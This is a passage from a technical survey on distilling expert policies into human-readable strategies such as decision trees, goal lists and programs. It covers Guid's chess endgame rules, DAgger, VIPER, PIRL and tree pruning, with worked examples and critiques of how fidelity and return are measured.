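The outer sum runs over the positions s in P_A with their recorded moves a₁. The inner sum runs over the legal moves a₂, each weighted by the probability that the strategy chooses it. The distance d between two moves comes from a chess engine. The researchers used Stockfish 14, a very strong program from 2021, and Maia-1600, which imitates human players. They learned strategies from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested them on 100 more. Measured with Stockfish, the strategies came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did.

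Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, had earlier measured distance as the difference between the engine's evaluation of a move and its evaluation of the best move. They tried seven tactics on 325,830 positions from online games, with Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia that plays like a beginner. Some of their results:

| Tactic | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish 14 | Divergence from Maia |
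|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Fork the king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Uncover a threat by another piece | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

All seven tactics were further from Stockfish than random moves were, and five of the seven were closer to Maia. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play. They also consider the threat rule too general because it applies almost everywhere (96% coverage).

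The comparison with random play is less reliable than it appears in the table. A tactic could offer up to three moves, and the formula adds up their errors with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, while the random player seems to have offered only one move. If the fork rule always offered three equally bad moves, its error of 676 would correspond to about 317 for a single move, slightly better than random. The positions also differ, since a fork is possible only when the opposing king is exposed to attack, and more may be at stake there. Both engines also looked only one move ahead.

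A fairer test would compare the strategy with what the player would otherwise have done in the same positions. If a strategy covers a share c of the positions a player meets, and the player loses x per move when following it and y per move elsewhere, the average loss per move is cx + (1 − c)y. The strategy helps directly only if x is lower than the player's usual loss in the positions it covers. At 32% coverage, the player still gets no advice in 68% of positions, so the average depends mostly on y.

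### Ties, random choices and return ratios

Experts often have several equally good actions and choose among them arbitrarily. If petrol in town 2 cost €15, a driver with some in the tank could buy or wait and expect to pay the same overall. An expert program might always buy because "buy" comes first in its list of actions. A description that waits would then score lower on agreement, and a learner that maximises agreement may use a leaf to reproduce the program's arbitrary choice. Measuring the value lost avoids this problem because the loss is zero for both actions. Krishnan and Martens's measure also avoids it, since the distance between equally good moves is zero. Another solution is to count any optimal action as a match.

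Whether two actions are equally good depends on the reward. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, Guid's rook move is as good as the quicker king move. If it is also rewarded for winning quickly, the rook move is worse because it delays the win by five moves.

An expert may also choose at random, for example going left 60% of the time and right 40%. A description that always goes left agrees with this expert 60% of the time, while two independent copies of the expert would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A description can therefore score higher on agreement by leaving out the randomness. That may be harmless, but in rock-paper-scissors a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices. Measuring the value lost doesn't reveal this problem if the calculation assumes an opponent who never adapts. Comparing the probabilities of whole runs is safer. Rohatgi and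 colleagues note that when the state includes the full history and total reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap in return equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of runs.

Return ratios have a different weakness, because they depend on the zero point of the reward scale. If every step of the ten-step task gave one extra point regardless of the action taken, A would score 19 points against the expert's 20, and its ratio would rise from 90% to 95% even though it played the same way. In the petrol drive, the rule "buy only if the tank is empty" has a ratio of 84% because reaching the coast is worth €50. The ratio would be 95% if the coast were worth €100 and zero if it were worth €30, although the rule costs the driver €3.75 more than the expert's policy in every case. If we counted only the petrol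 bills, as negative returns, the ratio would be 114%, and the rule would wrongly appear better than the expert.

Kohler and colleagues avoid this by placing each policy between an agent that acts at random and the expert:

normalised return(h) = (J(h) − J(random)) / (J(π*) − J(random))

Adding the same amount to every policy's return doesn't change the normalised return. A driver who tosses a coin whenever there is a choice earns €18.13 on average, so the rule's normalised return is 33%, whatever the coast is worth. The figure still depends on the chosen baseline, and a very poor random agent can make any sensible policy look close to perfect. Normalising also can't correct for a constant added to each step of a task that may end early, because longer runs collect the constant more often, which can change which policy is best.

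### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Someone who wants to predict the expert should measure how often the description agrees with it in the states where they will encounter it, which are usually the states the expert itself visits. How much each disagreement would hurt performance doesn't matter for this purpose. If the expert chooses actions randomly, the description should give their probabilities, so that a reader can check, for example, whether the expert goes left six times in ten.

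An inspector who uses a simpler description of the expert's policy to look for faults needs to know every state in which the two differ, including rare ones, and the largest value lost in any of them. "Buy if the tank is empty or petrol is cheap" agrees with the optimal policy on 96% of decisions, but an inspector who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the expert buys useless petrol in town 3. If the description replaces the expert, how closely the two match no longer matters for this purpose, because the inspector can check the description itself. Bastani and colleagues verified the decision trees that would do the controlling. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, they found a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball, and they could fix the fault by making the paddle slightly longer.

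For a strategy that people will carry out, return matters most, and value lost helps to explain the return. The performance difference lemma holds for any policy, including h̃, the policy a person actually follows when trying to use the description. When the formula uses the states that person reaches, it measures the value lost to bad instructions and to mistakes in following them on the same scale. A researcher with a tablebase can therefore go through recorded games and calculate the value lost by each move.

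The loss assigned to each move needs careful interpretation, though, because V* assumes that the expert takes over after the move. If only winning counts, a move that keeps a theoretical win is assigned no loss, even if it leads to a position that no human can win. The lemma then attributes the whole loss to the later move that gave the win away. Roycroft began his games against the tablebase from won positions, and some of his worst decisions may have been moves that were assigned no loss.

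## Choosing the words and the form of the strategy

How short a description can be without making costly mistakes depends largely on its vocabulary. The chess endgame of king, bishop and knight against a bare king gives a small example. The attacker can force mate only in a corner of the colour the bishop moves on. That leaves two suitable corners, and the attacker has to decide which one to drive the defending king towards. Suppose the expert policy decides by which side of a long diagonal the king is on. Chess players letter the columns a to h from the left and number the rows 1 to 8 from the bottom, so a tree for this policy could read:

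- Is the bishop on a dark square?
  - Yes: is the defending king below the diagonal from a8 to h1?
    - Yes: drive it to a1.
    - No: drive it to h8.
  - No: is the defending king above the diagonal from a1 to h8?
    - Yes: drive it to a8.
    - No: drive it to h1.

The tree contains three questions, of which a player answers only two. But tree-learning programs usually work with thresholds on numbers, such as "the bishop's column is at most 4". If a tree for the same policy uses only such questions about the columns and rows of the two pieces, every leaf covers a rectangular block of bishop squares. Any block of two or more squares contains both colours, so the tree has to identify exactly which of the 64 squares the bishop is on. For each of these squares, it needs 15 leaves to follow the diagonal in steps. The full tree therefore has 64 × 15 = 960 leaves and 959 questions, and its longest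 path has at least ten questions.

Trees of this size also occur in practice. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) imitates neural networks that control a team of agents, using 50 numerical features. Trees with a depth limit of 15 had about 1,800 questions per agent, and trees with a limit of 20 had about 4,200. A computer can check trees this large, but nobody could follow them. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) produces a tree with only 100 leaves, though one path is 18 questions long. Its questions are about which busbar (a conductor inside a substation) a piece of equipment is connected to, and grid engineers already think in those terms. The tree agreed with its expert in 78.3% of test states. A collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total agreed in only 63.3%, so the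 larger model was not more faithful on this task. The two papers' tasks are too different to show how much of the gap in tree size comes from the vocabulary of the questions.

A good predicate shortens the text, but people still have to learn it. A chess player needs no effort to learn "dark square" because the board is coloured. The "king area" in Guid's rules, which involves multiplying by eight, takes much more effort. Extra predicates also give a learner more possible rules to choose from. In the formula that Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used for their limit on learning, going from six predicates to twelve raises the number of possible single rules from 432 to 3,456.

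Designers can reduce this burden by using words that users already know. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its predicates for controlling mobile networks from published telecom standards. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) sets its tree's thresholds to numbers already used in its tests, so that a learned rule reads like a hand-written one. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) adds the stricter condition that designers should remove any input whose effect a domain expert can't explain to other people, however transparent the model is.

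### A chess master and a program write rules together

Roycroft had searched a tablebase for useful concepts by himself. Guid, working with Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko, divided that job between a learning program and a chess master. They wanted to produce textbook instructions for the bishop-and-knight mate.

Every rule in their system has the form "IF conditions THEN goal". A goal is a change in the position, such as bringing the defending king closer to the edge, and the player has to find the moves that achieve it. The player must be able to force it within six plies, or three moves by each side. The master chose this limit because he thought club players could look that far ahead.

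Guid gives an example of the dialogue from one position. The program had found a goal by itself, driving the defending king towards the edge, but the tablebase showed that the player could achieve this goal with a certain bishop move and still end up further from mate. So the program displayed the position and prompted the master for a better goal and his reasons.

The master replied that driving the king to the edge was fine, but that students would learn more from building a barrier and squeezing the king into the corner. The vocabulary had no word for this, so the researchers added "king area". They then translated his comment into a rule the program could use: if the king area is large, reduce it, and make it as small as possible. Without "as small as possible", the rule would also have accepted a knight move that gives the king more freedom.

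The program can add to the master's suggestions as well. In the simpler endgame of king and rook against king, he proposed restricting a defending king that was near the edge but still free to move about. The program turned his argument into this rule:

IF the king's distance from the edge is below 3 AND it is not constrained
THEN constrain it AND do not let its distance from the edge increase

The program added the final condition after finding that letting the king leave the edge delays mate. The master could accept or reject such additions.

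The program then looks for counterexamples, positions where the player can achieve the goal but end up further from mate. It picks the one with the longest distance to mate and asks the master whether he would correct a student who played that way. The rook move that leads to mate in 11 moves instead of 6 came up this way, as did a bishop move in the bishop-and-knight endgame that squeezes the king but leads to mate in 10 moves instead of 8. The master accepted both. If he had objected, he could have changed the rule's conditions or its goal. In effect, he decided one position at a time which departures from the expert policy to allow.

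According to Guid, the master could not have stated such precise instructions at the start, and he was unaware of some of the concepts that ended up in them. This difficulty seems common. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* observes that experts cannot supply all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results of learning first.

### From eleven rules to instructions for students

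The finished model has 11 rules, and the student's version has ten goals and a default. The student always tries the highest goal on the list that is achievable:

1. Give checkmate.
2. Get the knight ready for the checkmate.
3. Confine the king to two squares at the right corner.
4. Build a barrier and shrink the area behind it.
5. Approach the king from the centre of the board.
6. Block its way to the wrong corner.
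7. Push it towards the right corner.
8. Push it towards the edge.
9. Bring your own king closer.
10. Bring the knight closer.

If none of these is possible, the student should at least keep the two kings close together. The "right" corner is a corner square of the colour the bishop moves on.

The students' version leaves out much of each rule. The machine's version of goal 6 has the five conditions described earlier, including keeping the knight off the edge, but the student reads only the part that describes progress. Guid expected people to recognise, "at least eventually", that letting the king escape from the edge gets them nowhere, whereas a computer needs an explicit condition for this.

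Ordering the goals by priority also shortens the strategy. Sometimes the defender can avoid being pushed towards the right corner only by allowing immediate mate. The instruction about pushing needs no exception for this case, because mate is a higher goal and higher goals always apply.

Guid also used the rules to generate illustrations. A program played out the endgame from random positions, and the position that came up most often under each goal became the diagram for that goal. One printed example game starts 31 moves from mate and takes 33. The advice for each of the first five moves is to approach the king from the central side.

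### How well the rules worked

Guid tested the rules on 100 random positions in which mate was at least 28 moves away with best play. A program searched six plies ahead and followed the rules against a perfect defender. When several moves achieved the current goal, it chose the quickest route to mate in one version of the test and the slowest in the other. It gave mate in all 100 positions, after 32 moves on average with the quickest choices and 38 with the slowest. Mate is never more than 33 moves away in this endgame, so the slowest choices took between 5 and 10 moves longer on average than best play. Both averages are within the 50 moves that the rules of chess allow. Three leading chess engines of the time, also limited to six plies, failed to mate within 50 moves from any of the positions.

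The comparison with the engines shows that the rules contain knowledge that a short search lacks, but not that a person could use them. The program examined every line of play for three moves by each side, so it never overlooked an achievable goal. The slowest setting resembles a student who reaches the right goal clumsily, but students may also pick the wrong goal or lose the knight. The program also followed the full rules, including the conditions that the students' text leaves out. No student took part, so in the earlier notation, the test measured J(h) for the machine's version and provided no evidence about J(h̃).

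Three chess teachers, two of whom selected Slovenian national squads, read the instructions and considered them suitable for teaching. Their experience gives this judgment some weight, but the study did not test whether students would learn from the instructions.

For the rook endgame, Guid asked four grandmasters how human the play looked. They watched 30 games, of which the rules had played 10 and the tablebase another 10, with 10 further games mixed in to make the task harder. They rated each from 1 (like a computer) to 10 (like a human):

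| Grandmaster | Rules | Tablebase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| B | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| C | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| D | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All four found the rules more human, although the first saw a much smaller difference than the others. However, the rook mate is far easier than the bishop and knight mate, and a style that a grandmaster recognises as human may still be too hard for a beginner.

*Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames* (Guid, Možina and colleagues, 2013) describes a later, web-based tutor that selects a goal for the student and then uses a search engine to check every move. Because the tutor selects the goal, the student doesn't have to work out which goals are achievable, one of the hardest parts of the strategy. In another mode, students play without interventions and get only basic hints on request, which is closer to a real game. The tutor had yet to be evaluated.

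### Trees, lists, goals, stages, programs and equations

Ordered goals are compact because they leave the player to work out the moves. This suits chess, where players are used to looking ahead, better than tasks that require an immediate reaction. Van den Herik's older model of the bishop-and-knight mate describes the kinds of position a player should reach. Guid thought that one improvement at a time would be easier to memorise than a sequence of such positions, which is plausible, but he did not test it.

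Dividing a task into stages also reduces how much a person has to keep in mind. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, divided endgames into stages automatically, using the tablebase's distance to mate. Each stage has its own objective and evaluation function, a formula that scores positions for a search program. Sadikov and Bratko wanted play that reaches its subgoals reliably, as a human expert's does, even if it takes longer. A student could remember the stages, but would need a goal stated in words in place of each formula.

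In a tree, readers answer only the questions on their own path and always reach an action. They can also easily check what would happen if one fact changed. *ConceptTree* (2026), for example, uses a robot policy in which each question tests one named concept, so someone can change a concept and recompute the decision. However, a condition that matters in several branches has to be repeated in each. Rule lists avoid some of this repetition by handling exceptions first, but then readers can't understand a rule on its own.

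The language a program is written in determines how much more it can express than a tree or a list. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns policies as programs, acknowledges that if the best strategy needs loops and the language has none, the learned program may be readable but worse than it could be. A larger language can express more, but it makes the search harder and gives the reader more to learn.

An equation is the natural choice when many small influences add up. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns programs that decide which job a factory should do next, and one of them contains the condition

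1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the condition holds, the factory gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO is high when many operations are available, and ST is high when their durations vary a lot. A decision tree would need many thresholds to imitate this one line, but a foreman could hardly use the line without a calculator.

Few studies have compared these forms directly with people. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people recruited online saw an agent's policy as a tree, a program, a basic text or a modified text. Participants made more correct predictions with the tree than with either text, even after the researchers weighted answers by confidence. Yet they rated the modified text as more useful than the tree, and they found the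 program the hardest form to use. Participants with little computing experience predicted better with the modified text than with the tree. The best form for prediction therefore depends on the reader's computing experience, and the form people prefer would be the wrong choice for most of those with more experience. The study tested only prediction, so it doesn't show which form people can best carry out.

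### Language models as authors

Language models can now supply the vocabulary for a policy, write the policy or put it into words. The iTRACE system in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* starts from images of a video game. A model that handles both images and text names the features that matter. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. The model then writes code to measure each feature, and iTRACE trains a decision tree to play using the measurements. The decision trees performed as well as neural networks that learned directly from the images. Models of this kind sometimes describe things that aren't there, so iTRACE gives them outlines of the objects in the image, produced by a separate program.

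*SemTree* (2026) expands the vocabulary where it is inadequate. After each round, a language model reads the cases that the current tree got wrong and proposes eight new yes-or-no questions. Each question comes with written criteria for answering yes, no or unknown, and a judge model supplies the answers. The meaning of a question therefore depends partly on the judge, and a person who answers it differently will reach a different leaf even if they follow the tree correctly. Before giving a tree like this to people, a designer should check that they answer its questions as the judge does.

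Models also write whole policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an early system, Code as Policies (2023), which generated Python programs that combine a robot's basic movements with conditional rules, so no specially designed language was needed. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that earlier systems also left the model to guess the numbers in the program, which often gave poor results, and adds a numerical search to tune them. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), a coding agent reads the source code of a simulated environment, writes a policy for it, and improves the policy with feedback. The agent has no expert to imitate, and its program has to run but doesn't have to be something other people can follow.

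*Trace2Policy* (2026) stays closer to imitation. A language model wrote 62 judgment rules, in four groups, from records of experts' decisions on appeals, such as those over who is liable for damaged goods. The rules are meant for software agents, which can consult all 62 every time. A person would need at least the grouping to avoid reading the whole list for each case.

### Whether the wording matches the rule

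Errors can enter an explanation in words at two steps. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) fits a tree to an agent and gives a language model the path that led to one decision. The tree is an approximation, so the path shows only how the agent may have reasoned, and the language model can then misstate the path. If the tree differs from the expert in 10% of states and the wording differs from the tree in 5%, the wording may differ from the expert in up to 15%.

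*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that tying the language model to the decision-tree path greatly reduced invented claims compared with other ways of presenting the agent's observations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) notes that the approach needs inputs a decision tree can handle, which rules out dense inputs. Both systems explain single decisions, not whole policies.

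Verbal rules vary a good deal in how closely they match the original policy. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules of the form "IF this concept DESPITE those" from language models that judge whether text is harmful. The rules matched one judge's verdicts in 71% of cases on one dataset and 98% on another.

*Scheduling That Speaks* suggests automatically checking that explanations of its programs mention only concepts in the program and give the correct sign for each influence. This would catch an invented cause but not an omitted one. The paper explains the condition above as choosing the job with most work remaining when many operations are available and their durations vary little. This explanation passes the check, but it does not always match the program. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1, and take AO = 1, ST = 0.3, AM =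 1, JD = 1 and LD = 0. The sum is 1.00 + 1.20 − 0.84 − 0.84 − 0.55 = −0.03, so the program does not use the rule, even though both conditions in the explanation are met.

A stronger check is to translate the wording back into a formal rule and compare the two in as many states as possible. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses back-translation in a related field, turning sentences about who may access which data into formal rules. The rules were faithful to the sentences in 95.7% of 714 cases, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for other systems. Even that rate is low for a strategy made of many rules. If each of 11 rules had a 95.7% chance of being translated correctly, independently of the rest, all 11 would be correct only 62% of the time. With 62 rules, the figure would be about 7%. Strategy rules may be easier or harder to translate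 than access rules, but a high success rate per rule doesn't ensure that the whole strategy is translated correctly.

### The work behind the vocabulary

Reports of learned strategies tend to give the number of rules but less detail about the people whose work kept that number small. In Guid's case, the master supplied the concepts, judged the counterexamples and set the depth of search, and someone turned his remarks into code.

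The chess tactics of Krishnan and Martens depended on human choices, even though a program called PAL learned the patterns from examples. Eduardo Morales, who built PAL in 1992, gave it predicates for threats, pieces standing in line and making a move. PAL generates new examples by altering old ones, and a person has to label whether each one fits the concept. Krishnan and Martens then selected seven patterns, added move suggestions to them, rewrote the one for pins so that it involved a move, and translated everything into Python by hand. Saulières mentions another system whose rules are not always true, so an expert has to pick out the good ones.

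Language models do part of this work. The iTRACE paper reports that its method needs no human annotation, but someone still supplies basic knowledge about the game and a varied set of example images, and the code for features such as speed was adapted by hand.

It is less clear what happens when no person has suitable concepts to begin with. Guid proposed two bishops against a knight, the endgame Roycroft failed to master, as a next step, and argued that the dialogue could work for any endgame with a tablebase. But in the bishop-and-knight mate, the master could build on a general plan that chess books already taught. No method was known for two bishops against a knight, so a master looking at the program's counterexamples would have had much less to build on.

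## Fitting a small tree or program to the expert

Once a designer has chosen a vocabulary and a form, a computer can search for the description. The simplest method is to look for one that reproduces the expert's recorded decisions, and most later methods fix some weakness in this approach.

### Copying, and then asking the expert again

For plain copying, the behavioural cloning described earlier, researchers usually fit the tree to the expert's records with CART, a 1984 algorithm that tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the expert's actions. The Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a group of records is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of records with action k. Ten records with five "buy" and five "drive on" have an index of 0.5. If a question splits them into one group with four "buy" and one "drive on" and another with one "buy" and four "drive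 on", each group has an index of 0.32. CART then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a size limit or every group contains a single action. It never revises an earlier question, so the finished tree may not be the best of its size.

The records cover only the states the expert visits. A good racing driver rarely points the car at a wall, so a tree copied from that driver has no advice for getting away from one. DAgger, the procedure by Ross and colleagues whose guarantee appeared earlier, fills this gap:

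1. Run the expert, and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the expert would have done in those states, and add the answers to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records, and go back to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in early rounds, since a poor first tree may reach states that no later tree will. Ross and colleagues note that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best.

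Two older methods also train on states the learner itself reaches, but the policies they produce would be awkward to read. One trains a separate policy for each time step, so a task of 50 steps would need 50 trees. The other chooses at random among several policies. DAgger returns a single policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

### Weighting the states where mistakes are expensive

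DAgger in its basic form treats all disagreements alike. VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues, keeps DAgger's rounds but gives each recorded state a weight:

w(s) = V*(s) − min Q*(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by the expert's value minus the value of the worst action. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new sample from the records, selecting states with probability proportional to their weight. CART needs no changes, because states with higher weights appear more often in its training data. Q-DAgger is the general form of the method, for policies of any kind.

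In an invented example of one round, a delivery robot can go fast or slow, and the records so far contain 100 states of four kinds. Going fast near the kerb tips the robot over and ends the run.

| State | Records | Expert's action | Value if fast | Value if slow | Weight | Share of new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, far from kerb | 50 | fast | 20 | 19 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Wet, far from kerb | 30 | slow | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7.5% |
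| Dry, near kerb | 10 | slow | 0 | 16 | 16 | 40% |
| Wet, near kerb | 10 | slow | 0 | 16 | 16 | 40% |

The weights of all 100 records add up to 400. Dry states near the kerb account for 160 of that, so their expected share rises from 10% to 40%.

Suppose the tree can have only one split. The rule "slow if wet, otherwise fast" disagrees with the expert in 10 of the 100 original records, while "slow near the kerb, otherwise fast" disagrees in 30. Without weights, CART produces the wet rule. In the new sample, the wet rule is wrong 40% of the time and the kerb rule only 7.5%, so VIPER produces the kerb rule. Over the original records, the wet rule's mistakes lose 160 points and the kerb rule's lose 30.

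With two actions, the weight equals the value lost by a mistake, but with more actions it can be too high. At a junction where turning left is best, going straight on is nearly as good and reversing is fatal, the weight is large even if none of the candidate trees would ever reverse. For experts that don't provide values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the expert gives to each action. This measures how sure the expert is, and an expert may be very sure about a choice that hardly matters.

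Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, point out that DAgger and VIPER need an expert they can consult continuously, such as a tablebase, and so can't work from a file of old recordings alone. Their method fits a simple policy, such as a weighted sum, to a fixed set of recorded runs. It rewards the policy for favouring actions that are valuable under the expert, and penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Their motivating example is financial trading, where prices barely move most of the time and buying or not buying makes little difference, so a simple policy should be most accurate when prices jump. They report that the method can beat plain copying in such tasks. However, its guarantee is very loose. It multiplies the squared difference between the policies by γ/(2(1−γ)³), which is 495,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, while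 the return cannot exceed 100.

### A perfect Pong player with 384 questions

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on the Atari game Pong, with a neural network as the expert. Instead of the image, the tree received a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A game has 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree that won every point, as the expert did. The researchers also looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger:

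| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These counts include the leaves, so the perfect tree has 384 questions and 385 leaves.

The tree is small enough for a computer to calculate how far the inputs for a given game state can shift before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the larger DAgger tree. On a neural network, a leading verification program took up to eleven minutes for four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

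But nobody could play by following the tree. A tree with 385 leaves has at least one path of nine or more questions, and a player would have to work through a path again at every moment while the ball is moving. Some questions may also concern the paddle's acceleration, or how fast that acceleration is changing, which a player can't read off the screen. Accepting a score of 20 instead of 21 cuts the tree to a sixth of its size. A designer with human players in mind should probably accept the lower score, although the smaller tree still has 63 questions, which is a lot to learn.

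The size of the tree depends heavily on the task. VIPER needed a tree with only one question to keep a pole upright on a cart moving to the right, but it needed 9,757 nodes to reach 96% of the expert's return on a simulated running robot.

### Filling in a program sketch

Programs are harder to fit than trees because a small edit can change the behaviour completely. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) therefore has the designer supply a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves the details open. The paper tests this method, PIRL, on a car-racing simulator, where the sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects a reading towards a target, using the current gap between the two, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in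 the reading.

The search goes like this:

1. Train a neural network to drive by trial and error, and record a lap.
2. Generate several programs that fit the sketch, tune their numbers to imitate the network, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the network would have done at each moment.
4. List programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones. Tune each, and keep the one closest to the network on all the records.
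5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

The network serves as a guide because closeness to it is a simpler target than reward, which depends on a whole lap and varies erratically from one program to the next. Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Their lap times, in minutes and seconds, were:

| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
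| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without "if" | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none |
| Program found without its own laps | none | none |
| Program found without the sketch | none | none |

"None" means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish. Without the program's own laps, the method only copies the network, so those programs had no guidance once they strayed from the network's line. The full method still produced a program that was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one.

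One resulting program controls acceleration with just two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. It then sets

acceleration = 3.97 × (gap to target) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − present engine speed)

An engineer can see what this program is for, but no driver could do the calculation while driving. In van Emden and Vellino's terms, it is human-intelligible but not human-executable. Verma and colleagues offer the program itself as evidence that it is readable, and say that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment.

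They also found that the program could drive on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed every time. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suggested that the program's slower driving, rather than its simplicity, explained this. They trained new networks with a reward that gave speed half as much weight. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, about seven in ten could finish each of two new tracks. All four that learned the harder track finished both of their new tracks, and they drove the harder track faster than the program did. Networks were difficult to train this way, and 28 of 45 attempts never learned their own track. Even so, the result removes most of the reason to expect a program to generalize better just because it is a program.

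### Limits, pruning and penalties

The simplest way to keep a description short is to cap its size. People who can consult the tree while deciding need a cap on depth, which limits how many questions they answer for one decision, although a tree of depth ten can still have 1,024 leaves. People who have to memorise the tree need a cap on leaves instead. A cap of 16 keeps the whole tree small, but one path could still contain 15 questions.

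Another option is to fit a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied neural networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. The first removes everything below a given depth. The second replaces a question with a leaf when nearly all the records that reach it have the same action. The third runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and runs the tree again to measure the effect on the return. If a batch of cuts lowers the return too much, the algorithm halves the batch and tries again, which isolates the nodes that the return depends on. After every cut, it merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

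The petrol tree is small enough to prune by hand in this third way. Its least-used leaf, for cheap petrol in town 3, is used in one decision out of 24. Without it, the driver buys there and the average return falls from €23.75 to €22.50. If the designer lets each step lose up to 10% of the original return (€2.38), the algorithm keeps this cut. Removing the price question next would leave the rule "buy only if the tank is empty", which earns €20. That loses another €2.50, so the algorithm restores the question and the tree keeps three leaves. With a tolerance of 5%, the algorithm would reject even the first cut. Ringer and Tokic also set an overall floor, so that many small losses can't add up to a large one.

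In most of their tasks, pruning by use kept more of the return than the other two methods. Here are some of the steps for a simulated moon landing, where the neural expert earned 262:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the expert's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 713 | 218.1 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fitted noise in the data. Chance may also have contributed, because these trees' returns varied widely, with standard deviations of 91 to 158. Anyone who picks the best-scoring tree from such a list should test it again on fresh runs, because luck probably raised its score.

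Pruning can't restore performance that was lost when the tree was first fitted to the expert. For the simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 before any pruning, compared with 8,898 for its expert, although it could have up to 1,024 leaves. Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor guide to how well people understand a tree, and they did not test their trees on people.

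A designer can instead penalize complexity during the search, for example by subtracting an amount c for every question the user has to answer. This is the cost of effort used earlier to compare the two invented strategies. The four-leaf petrol tree takes 5.6 questions per trip on average, the three-leaf tree 4.75 and the two-leaf tree 3. The four-leaf tree scores best when c is below about €1.43, and the two-leaf tree scores best above that. The three-leaf tree, where pruning stopped, never scores higher than both of the others. Rarely used branches add little to a per-question penalty, so it suits a reader with the text at hand better than one who must remember every branch.

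### When a small tree can't sustain what the expert does

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that an imperfect copy of the expert can be much worse than a different policy designed for a small tree, because the expert learned its behaviour without any limit on size. This is an objection to methods that shrink a copy of the expert, since they assume that the best small policy resembles it. The earlier example of the robot that should practise a layup instead of a dunk illustrates the same problem.

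In a task built to illustrate this problem, a car travels 50 units along a three-lane road. It earns 0.9 points per unit in the first lane, which has no potholes, and one point per unit in the other two, where it loses five points for every pothole it hits. An expert who knows where the potholes are switches lanes to avoid them. A shallow tree can't store all their positions, so a tree trained to copy the expert still tries to switch lanes but hits potholes. It would do better to stay in the first lane and collect about 45 points.

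One response is to keep imitation but change the expert. Rajabpour and colleagues explain that PROPEL, the 2019 successor to PIRL, trains the neural network so that it doesn't drift too far from what the program can express. The more common response is to optimise the tree's own return.

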